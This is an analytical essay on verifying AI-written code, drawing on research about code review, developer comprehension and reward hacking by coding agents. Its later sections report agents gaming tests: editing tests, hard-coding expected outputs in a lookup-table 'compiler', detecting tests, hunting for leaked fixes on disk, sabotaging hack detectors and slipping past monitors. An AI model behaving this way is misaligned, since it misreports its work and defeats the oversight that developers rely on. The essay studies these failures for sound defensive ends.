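Osmani proposes addressing missing intent by having the agent record what it was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. A note saying that the refund function "compares each request with the original payment" might have alerted a colleague to the mistake. A team could still follow Anthropic's advice to keep the author's reasoning from the AI reviewer by withholding the note until the reviewer has finished its first review.

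## The case that some of what engineers want cannot be written as a check

An agent's note about its intentions helps only a reader who can tell whether those intentions made sense. To judge that, the reader has to know why earlier engineers built the program the way they did. Some engineers consider this knowledge part of the program's quality, even though it is in people's heads and not in the code.

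Suppose the only two engineers who understand the shop's payments module resign. The tests still pass, the linter still reports no problems and any proofs still hold, because the code hasn't changed. An AI reviewer would have no reason to change its verdict. But the shop will now find it much harder to add a second currency, or to work out why a customer received the same refund twice.

No check on the code can detect this loss, whether an engineer wrote the check as a rule or a model learned it from examples. Advocates of this view usually also claim, more contentiously, that even some properties of the code itself, such as whether a change fits the design around it, can't be stated as rules.

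### Programming as theory building

The classic argument for both claims is *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), by the computer scientist Peter Naur. He held that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. A person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is written as it is, and they can see how to fit in a new requirement.

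His main example is a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, which group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B received the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have ruined its simplicity. Group A noticed at once and suggested simple alternatives within the existing structure. Other programmers then took over group B's compiler without this help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

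Naur argues that extending a program well depends on recognising similarities in the world it deals with. If a shop starts to offer store credit, someone has to decide whether giving a customer credit is more like a refund, a payment or a discount. He thought no list of criteria could settle such questions, because people recognise these similarities as they recognise a face or a tune, without being able to say how. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly. Some of these extend the design naturally and others are "unintegrated patches", and only people who have what Naur calls the theory of the program can tell them apart.

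Naur called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He thought the theory was strictly impossible to recover from documentation alone, and generally advised a new team to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already understand it.

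The evidence is thin, because Naur relied on cases he had experienced or heard about. The compiler's documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, so a more careful reader might have used them. His comparison with faces is also weaker now, because software recognises faces even though nobody wrote down the criteria. An AI reviewer might learn to spot an unintegrated patch in the same way, so the argument works better against linter rules than against learned judgements of code. But judging each patch well would not by itself teach anyone at the shop how the payments module works.

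### What review does besides finding bugs

Code review is one of the main ways such knowledge spreads. For *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied it at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 employees, sorting 570 review comments, and surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common motive for review, and 44% of the programmers ranked it first. But only 14% of the comments concerned defects, and most of those were about simple logical errors such as a missed corner case. The largest category, at 29%, was improvements unrelated to correctness, such as making code easier to read. Questions and answers about what a change did and why were the second largest.

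All but one of the interviewees also saw review as a way to learn. One senior developer said a review was not as good as it could have been if the reviewer learned nothing about that area of the code. Such learning rarely shows in the comments, though. Only 12 of the 570 explicitly passed on knowledge, for example by pointing the author to documentation, and Bacchelli and Bird admit that they lack hard evidence of how often learning happens.

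Reviewers also need the knowledge that reviewing gives them. In the survey, 82% of the programmers said reviewers who know the changed files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects.

AI reviewers seem to do a narrower job than human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects into Bacchelli and Bird's categories. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments dealt with defects or code improvements, while human reviewers also asked about the reasons for a change and explained conventions. Between 85% and 87% of AI-started reviews ended after the AI's first comment. The code's author can learn from that comment, but no colleague learns from writing it.

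*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

### Three changes that pass every check

Some design faults do no harm until the program has to change, so running it today won't reveal them. Suppose an online shop accepts refunds within 30 days, and its payments module enforces the limit. An agent writes the page where customers request refunds, and adds new code to calculate the deadline instead of calling the existing function. Both calculations are correct, and every check passes. When the shop later extends the limit to 60 days, an engineer updates the payments module, but the page still rejects requests after 30 days.

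Once someone has noticed the duplication, the shop can add a test that compares the two deadlines, or a linter rule against copied code. The linter rule would miss a copy that the agent had written differently, such as a comparison of dates instead of a count of days. It might also flag code that only looks the same. If passwords also expire after 30 days, merging that limit with the 30-day deadline would be a mistake, because the shop may want to change one without the other. Agents may be prone to duplicating code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study of one Python project in which agents often did not reuse existing code when they could have.

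The agent might also add a library that calculates sales tax but handles only dollars. The shop sells only in dollars, so its tests pass, but the library will get in the way next year when the shop starts selling in euros. A linter can easily reject this library once somebody has seen the problem. An article published by O'Reilly recommends broader rules called architecture fitness functions, which automatically test whether code respects the structure of the system. According to the article, AI-written code is especially likely to be correct locally but inconsistent with the architecture. A general rule against anything that obstructs a planned change would need a list of the plans. An AI reviewer could probably use such a list if the shop kept it up to date.

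A fix can also go in the wrong place. Suppose the agent receives a report of the double refund and changes the refund page to refuse any request that would take the total refunded above the payment. The tests all go through the page, so they pass. A year later the shop gives its support staff a tool that calls the payments module directly, and the double refund happens again. A test of the payments module, or a proof that the module preserves the refund invariant, would have caught this. But no general rule determines where a fix belongs. A limit on refunds belongs in the payments module, while a limit on the length of a customer's message may belong on the page. The problem is older than coding agents. Naur quotes a study of a large commercial system in which "decisions were implemented in the wrong block".

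### Turning every complaint into a rule

Teams that turn review comments into linter rules, as OpenAI's team does, can reply that someone has to notice each of these problems only once, so every new rule leaves less that can't be checked. Many review comments can be turned into rules this way. Bacchelli and Bird found that a third of the improvement comments in their sample concerned unnecessary or unused code, which linters can often detect. They recommended automating such checks so that reviewers could look for subtler defects.

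Engineers can write down in a document some things that a linter can't check. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly practitioner articles, on the loss of understanding in AI-assisted work. Several of these sources recommend a written record of each change, like the one Osmani proposes, that also lists the known edge cases.

How far the uncheckable part can shrink depends on how often new kinds of complaint appear. A team could estimate this from a log of its complaints, though no team seems to have published one. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, the chance that the next complaint is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of complaints. If a team has logged 200 complaints and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind, about one in five future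 complaints will be of a new kind. Perfect rules against every known kind would then remove about 80% of complaints. The share of new kinds normally falls as the log grows, but it may fall slowly if there are many rare kinds.

The estimate also assumes that future work resembles past work, which is doubtful for software. Adding a second currency or a new support tool brings mistakes that nobody could have logged before. The log also depends on people noticing problems, and Group B would not have complained about its own patches. If engineers read less code, or no longer know the design well enough to object, complaints will become rarer without the code getting better.

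People also have to understand the rules. If the tax library adds support for euros, somebody has to know why the shop banned the library before allowing it again. A comment beside the rule could explain why, but many rules and pieces of code outlast the reasons for them. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' collection writes, "the codebase persists. The justification does not."

### How much developers understand of AI-written code

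*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested 35 students, academics and software developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's two methods and five in a prepared solution to the third task. They asked participants to find the faults, which had not been announced in advance.

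| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants understood the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than unfamiliar code. The extra 30 seconds of searching is also small compared with the roughly 10 minutes the chat saved in writing a method. But these were single methods, and some participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the program. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One recalled, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

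Coding agents may have a larger effect, because their users write even less of the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), participants worked on a website with either an agent or a chatbot and then answered questions about their code. Chatbot users scored 96% on recognising their own code, compared with about 59% for agent users. On questions about what the code was for, the scores were 86% and 63%. The agent users had longer and more complex code to remember, probably because they had completed more of the task, so the comparison is not quite even.

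Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues mention an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another experiment, with 15 participants, developers who frequently verified the AI's work tended to understand the code better.

These experiments measure what individuals understand, not what a team still knows years later. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system over time. The evidence for this erosion is mostly anecdotal. Tavantzis and colleagues quote one warning that a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Their collection of articles can't show how common the problem is, because people who write about a problem are likely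 to have met it.

Some practitioners propose checking developers instead of code. In one set-up, the coding agent quizzes developers about a change and blocks the commit until they can explain it. This would probably help developers who want to understand the change. But a correct answer is still a proxy for understanding, and a developer in a hurry could repeat another model's explanation.

### Whether people need to understand the code

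Some teams already manage without understanding much of their code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers describe handing bugs back to coding agents because people can't follow the code, then relying on tests to confirm that the old behaviour still works.

Monperrus (2026) proposes in *The End of Code Review* that AI review be enough for most changes. He argues that agents can serve every purpose of review, including spreading knowledge, because they can write explanations and design summaries at each merge. This is a position paper with no new data, and an explanation spreads knowledge only if somebody reads it. He concedes that teams risk losing some of the informal conversations in which people share unwritten knowledge, and suggests pair programming and mentoring as replacements.

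Naur assumed that only people could hold a program's theory. But by his test, a program is alive as long as someone can respond intelligently to requests for change. If an agent could do that reliably, losing the two engineers might do less harm than the shop feared. An agent often starts a session much as group B started its project, with the code and the documents. It can read them far faster than group B could, but if nobody at the shop knows the design, nobody can correct the agent as group A corrected group B.

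Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes and new architectures. These decisions need reviewers who know the code well, and reviewers have traditionally learned it partly by reading routine changes. Osmani points out that review doesn't serve this purpose for a developer working alone. But a team that runs a payments system would need another way to learn the code if its engineers stopped reading routine changes. The O'Reilly article suggests writing the tests for AI-assisted code by hand, because an engineer who can't write the test probably doesn't understand the code well enough to ship it.

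## Does the gap shrink as models improve and are pushed harder?

A team that no longer reads its code needs to know how often code that passes its checks is wrong, and whether better tools make such errors rarer. Researchers first measured this in automated program repair, years before language models could write useful patches. GenProg, a repair tool from 2009, changed a faulty C program by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in it. It kept the variants that passed the most tests and repeated the process until one passed them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs.

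Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*. GenProg had a plausible patch for only 18 of the 105 bugs, because some of the testing scripts had never checked the program's output. It had a correct patch for two. Most of the patches just removed functionality, which removes the failure and goes unnoticed if no other test covers the missing feature. A function that refuses every refund would stop the shop's double refunds in the same way. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, so with either tool only one plausible result in nine was correct.

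In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) tested GenProg and a similar repair tool on small C programs written by students. Each program had two separate test suites. The tools used one to repair the program, and the researchers held out the other to judge the result. The repairs rarely raised the share of held-out tests that passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches. Novice programmers also overfitted to their tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

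GenProg had no information about a program's purpose beyond its tests, so these results show roughly how well passing tests indicates correct code when the code is written without any understanding of the task. A language model also has the request and has been trained on a great deal of correct code. Since GenProg, models have become more capable, agents search for longer, and developers train models on the tests themselves. A new coding agent usually combines all three changes, which makes their effects hard to separate.

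### Whole programs and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building 30 programs from written specifications. The programs range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may do all three in one query. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

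In about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and an open-source agent that used several other models, nearly all visible scores were close to the maximum, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap was smaller for models that did better on a test of general knowledge, though even the strongest models had one. It was larger for longer programs, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it predicts the gap in any particular program poorly.

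Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, because a program that really met the specification would pass both sets of tests. This seems too broad, since a model that isn't capable enough would produce the same gap. Suppose every feature works on its own but has a 90% chance of working when combined with others. A held-out test that combines three features then passes 0.9³, or 73%, of the time, and the gap is 27 points without any reward hacking. For a stronger model with a 97% chance per feature, the gap is 9 points. If longer programs combine more features, their gaps will be larger. Both main findings could therefore come from limited ability.

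The programs that Zhao and colleagues inspected by hand have gaps for very different reasons:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| Database with a separate handler for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| C compiler that Claude built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

Codex's "compiler" is plainly a case of reward hacking. Codex worked out the right outputs for the visible test programs in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line table, so the program can't compile anything else. In the database, the code that groups rows can't use columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues accept that the agent wasn't deliberately hacking there, and they describe deliberate exploits as rare overall. The supervised compiler handles most valid programs but also accepts many invalid ones, because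 the test suite used to develop it contained only valid programs. Half of its held-out tests come from that same suite, so its 83.3% score may overstate its performance.

One of their experiments, which added visible tests of combined features, helps distinguish the two explanations. The extra tests should close the gap if an agent can make features work together but has no incentive to, and make little difference if it lacks the ability. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely moved on several other tasks. This suggests that each explanation is right for some tasks, but the database has only 11 held-out tests, so each test is worth about nine points.

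### Tests that contradict the request

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by making it impossible to pass honestly. It took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and either changed one expected result or added a test that contradicted an existing one. At the shop, this would be like asking for a function that never refunds more than the customer paid, then testing that a refund of 120 succeeds. The agents were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if the tests were wrong, so any agent that passed had disobeyed.

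GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one test's expected result had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On single-file competition problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others instead wrote code that recognised a particular test or returned different outputs for the same input.

More capable models generally cheated more, but not always. Within Anthropic's family, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On competition problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced it from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent hand the task to a person worked better there, cutting the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from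 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Stronger models can cheat more on impossible tasks and still have smaller gaps in SpecBench, because they need to cheat less often. In the earlier example, where a model improved from 40% correct attempts to 90%, passing the tests became weaker evidence of correctness only if more than 67% of the better model's wrong patches passed. GPT-5's 76% is above that threshold, but it comes from tasks with no honest solution and tests the agent could edit, so the rate on ordinary work is probably far lower. Even if half of the better model's wrong patches passed, 95% of its passing patches would be correct. On a hard task where it gets only 10% of attempts right, 18% of its passing patches would be correct. A more capable model can therefore be more trustworthy on routine work but less trustworthy on tasks it can barely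 do.

### Shortcuts on the hardest tasks

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models independently, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model in the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating, according to figures reported by R&D World:

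| Scoring of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Successes | Over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is about 24 times larger, although Sol did the same work. Leaving out the attempts that cheated removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but the result is not flattering to OpenAI.

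Sol's record doesn't show that each new model will cheat more. Luo and colleagues found no violations by the newer GPT-6 Astra on SWE-bench Pro, although Astra's access to the answers may have differed.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether agents look for the answer even when it isn't there. He gave eight recent models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3, 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. He had removed later changes from the projects' histories and blocked the network. Nearly every model still searched for the original fix, first in the project's history, then in the version-control system's internal storage, and then on the rest of the disk. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might have been left behind.

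Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately, did almost none of this. Its only flagged behaviour was looking at installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. Some of the other searches may be innocent too, since a stuck engineer might check whether a newer version has solved the problem. The study counts attempts to find the answer, none of which could succeed in this environment.

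Gui found more attempts to cheat on harder tasks, often after honest work had stalled. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. The results may differ because an agent must understand the code to satisfy a contradictory test, which is easier on an easy task, while looking for a finished answer requires much less understanding. Gui's measure of difficulty is also imperfect because it is based on how much a model's results vary between runs, so a task the model always fails looks as easy as one it always solves.

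To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to give several models the same tests, instructions and number of attempts, then group the tasks by how often each model solves them honestly. Within each group, they would count wrong patches that pass by accident separately from those that pass because of a shortcut. If a stronger model's advantage comes mainly from having fewer hard tasks, it should largely disappear within the groups. If the model is also better at exploiting tests, the share of shortcuts should rise.

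### More search with the same tests

SpecBench also found that the gap persisted as the search took more steps, and that in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of organising the search, including one that explores several branches and one that refines a single version, and none was reliably better. Claude Code's gap stayed between about 43 and 48 points under all three, while Codex's gap was largest when the search always kept the version with the best visible score.

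The lookup-table compiler shows how selection can make things worse. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program then chose the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, and discarded the only version that could compile a new program. This is an example of the extremal mechanism, where a strong search reaches a point where the score no longer tracks quality.

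But a growing gap is weak evidence that extra search makes the program worse. If the visible score rises from 60% to 100% while the held-out score rises from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 30, yet the program improves. The held-out score of the selected version is better evidence. In the compiler run, it fell from 43% to zero. Tracking that score at each step of every run, with the model unchanged, would show how often extra search makes the program worse and how often it improves the program by less than the visible score suggests.

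In an earlier version of their work, Zhao and colleagues followed three models through 100 steps of optimising code for graphics chips. The visible score measured how fast one piece of code ran in isolation, and the hidden score measured how fast a whole model trained using it. The gap between success on the two scores grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. They labelled every faster piece of code that didn't speed up training as reward hacking, but such code can be legitimate. If a piece of code takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of the total.

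They also tried asking the model to look for signs of hacking in its own search whenever the score improved. The measured hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics code, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems.

In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and blocked edits to the tests, but agents could still write code that detected them.

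### What models learn from training on tests

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team sorted a model's attempts at its training tasks by behaviour and recorded how often each kind passed the tests:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing the patch with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
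| Tampering with the grading scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the network where a task didn't need it. After that, only the two ways of finding an existing fix were associated with above-average pass rates. Training strengthens behavior that earns a reward, so it would presumably strengthen those two most. The table can't confirm this, because all the correlations are weak and agents may tamper mainly on tasks they are already failing.

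The team then compared training on tests alone with training that also used its monitor, which penalised attempts that took a known shortcut. These are the averages over three sets of SWE-bench tasks:

| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two, and it is lower with the monitor. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained on tests alone, although about four in ten of its passes involved a shortcut. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of clean solutions fell sharply. This is good evidence that the choice of reward matters, because the monitor was the main difference between the two runs.

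The fall to 0.56% is uncertain because the monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them afterwards, and the model may have learned some that the monitor misses. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating on ImpossibleBench's competition problems but only 42–65% on its SWE-bench tasks. The Qwen Team's monitor may do better because it reads the full record of each attempt and receives regular updates, but a separate check by people or a different monitor would make the result more convincing.

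Incorrect tests can also lead a model to break correct code. Suppose the shop's refund function keeps a correct running total, but one test mistakenly expects a second refund of 60 to succeed. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created such situations by swapping the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems. The model couldn't edit the tests. It could revise its program up to eight times, and after each attempt it saw one failing test, which might be a wrong one. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the revisions. With correct tests, Claude had improved with each revision.

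For most of the models, few of the errors were obvious tricks. Usually the model decided it had misunderstood the problem and started solving a different one. Chen and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but a model that trusts a wrong test over its own reading of the problem may just be making a bad judgement, as a junior engineer might.

Their training results are more worrying. They trained two small models, R1-Distill and Qwen3, to revise code using test results, then counted the errors of this kind:

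| Model | Before training | After training | With wrong tests added to the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

A trained model writes more correct programs, so it has more of them to break, but that explains only a small part of the rise. Qwen3's success rate on the unaltered problems rose only from 47.4% to 56.9%, while its errors nearly quadrupled. Adding training examples with wrong tests taught the models to keep correct code, but Qwen3 then did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, perhaps because it had become less likely to accept correct feedback.

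Training a model on tests it can exploit can also make it misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about known shortcuts, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those shortcuts worked. The model learned to use them, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users. In about 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still took the shortcuts. Because the researchers supplied the shortcuts, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

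Gui believes that the searches he observed are a habit models learned from training environments that leaked the answer. His study didn't test this, since he saw only finished models. One could test it by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, leaving the answer in the environment for only one of them, and then giving both copies new tasks with no answer to find. If only the copy trained with leaked answers searches for them, the leaks caused the habit. If both copies search, the habit came from earlier training or from rewarding passed tests in general, and fixing the leaks would not be enough to prevent it.

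### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Agents also learn from code that other agents have written. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small open models to exploit a weak test system. Either the prompt or earlier training data described three ways to get a pass without a correct answer. Prompts that prohibited these tricks delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it.

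The researchers then showed other models between three and ten of a trained model's passing programs as examples for new tasks. With ten examples from the more influential of two trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 85% of its programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. When GPT-5.5 received test failures and could try again, it used the trick about 25% of the time on tasks where its first attempt had failed.

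Whether a trick spreads further depends partly on how many honest solutions there are to copy. Suppose each agent sees k earlier passing programs, and a small share x of all such programs uses the trick. The chance that the agent sees one is about k × x. If it then copies the trick with probability θ, and solves the task honestly with probability u when it sees no trick, the share of passing programs that use the trick becomes roughly

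k × θ × x / u

The trick spreads if k × θ / u is greater than 1. With five examples (k) and a 10% chance of copying (θ), the result is about 0.6 for an agent that solves 80% of its tasks (u = 0.8), so the trick dies out. For an agent that solves 40%, the result is 1.25, so the trick spreads. On hard tasks, Hu and colleagues did see one trick become more common in a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original model had left. The comments justifying the trick also became more persuasive.

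The experiment differs from normal use because the researchers primed the first models and left the test system open. But a trick could spread in a similar way on a team whose agents learn from merged code, since one instance in the codebase could serve as an example for many later changes. Agents that assign work could make this worse. In the experiment, several of them gave more tasks to the model that used the trick because its record of passes looked better.

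Hu and colleagues also found that asking an agent to check its own code reduced the number of tricks, as did using a separate AI reviewer. But the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more tricks through when they could see that the tests had passed.

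## Does an AI reviewer judge independently of the tests and the author?

An AI reviewer that bases its verdict on the test results can't catch what the tests missed. Suppose 100 changes contain one fault each, the tests miss 10 of these faults, and an AI reviewer working alone would miss 30. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the tests' misses, it misses 30% of the 10 faults that got past the tests, so 3 remain. If the reviewer's 30 misses include all 10 of those faults, all 10 remain.

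A team therefore needs to know how many of the faults that get past the tests also get past the reviewer. Published figures, such as GitHub's estimates for Copilot, don't separate faults that get past the tests from those a test would have caught.

Even if the reviewer never sees the tests, it will probably miss more of the same faults than chance would predict, because some faults are harder for any check to find. Suppose that 50 of the 100 faults are easy and 50 are hard. The tests miss 1 easy fault and 9 hard ones, while the reviewer misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones. The tests still miss 10 faults in total and the reviewer 30, but about 4.6 faults now get past both, compared with 3 if their misses were independent.

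### Programs and judges that fail together

Engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write a missile-defence program from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

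In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents running 23 models. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed 200 screening tests, and the researchers ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them when they form a long, flat triangle. Agents made this mistake in all three programming languages. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both sometimes failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

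Having three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But more than half of the original failures came from one very bad program, which the other two could easily outvote. Voting can't correct the geometry mistake when two of the three programs share it.

These agents were writing code, but a model may well accept in review a mistake it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern with multiple-choice questions. A model that graded the others marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

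Reviewers from another company, such as GitHub's Rubber Duck, may share these errors. In the same data, sharing a company raised models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Neither study covers code review, but they suggest that choosing a reviewer from another company gives less protection than a team might expect.

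A shared assumption can spoil a test as well as a review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a real bug in an Android driver, where a check seemed to limit a user-supplied value but let through negative values that could cause an overflow. A model that assumes the check works will dismiss the warning. If the model instead writes a program to test the driver, it may make the same assumption and never supply a negative value, much as the shop's random test never included a refund of minus 50. Human reviewers had also missed the bug.

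A reviewer that reads the code before writing tests is especially likely to repeat the author's mistake. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) explains that models that read faulty code often write tests that assert the faulty behaviour. As with specifications, it would be safer for the reviewer to write its tests from the request before reading the code.

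### Cheating is easier to spot than missing code

AI judges do well when the problem is visible in the code. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI 154 hard problems from programming contests. The agents could read and edit both the tests and the script that ran them, so cheating was easy. The researchers held out up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents. They looked for cheating by running the held-out tests, checking whether the test files had changed, and asking AI judges to read each problem and the final code. People reviewed 27 suspicious solutions.

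On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. There were only 12 known cases, too few to show which judge is best. On nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers, GPT-5 disagreed with the human reviewers four times, though most of those cases were debatable.

The held-out tests added little. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but four of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. In three other cases, Claude Code used a shortcut that passed every test, including the held-out ones, but didn't solve the problem in general.

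The claim that GPT-5 missed nothing depends on which solutions people checked, and they mostly checked those that a judge or another detector had flagged. A cheat that every detector missed would therefore have counted as honest work. Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the remaining solutions and think such cases are unlikely. But if the detectors all miss the same kind of cheat, this method would probably not reveal it.

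The judges' instructions also listed tricks to look for, such as reading the test file or storing the expected outputs. These tricks leave suspicious lines in the code, whereas the faulty refund function has none because its fault is a missing running total. Gabor and colleagues warn that cheating is probably easier to detect in contest problems than in large codebases, and the judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on real projects.

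*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix issues in open-source Python projects. Missing code was also the most common fault there, with 76 of the 101 failed attempts leaving out something the issue required. In one, the agent had to make the web framework Django reject any value other than true or false. It added a sensible-looking check and a test for it, but the check let the number 1 through because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

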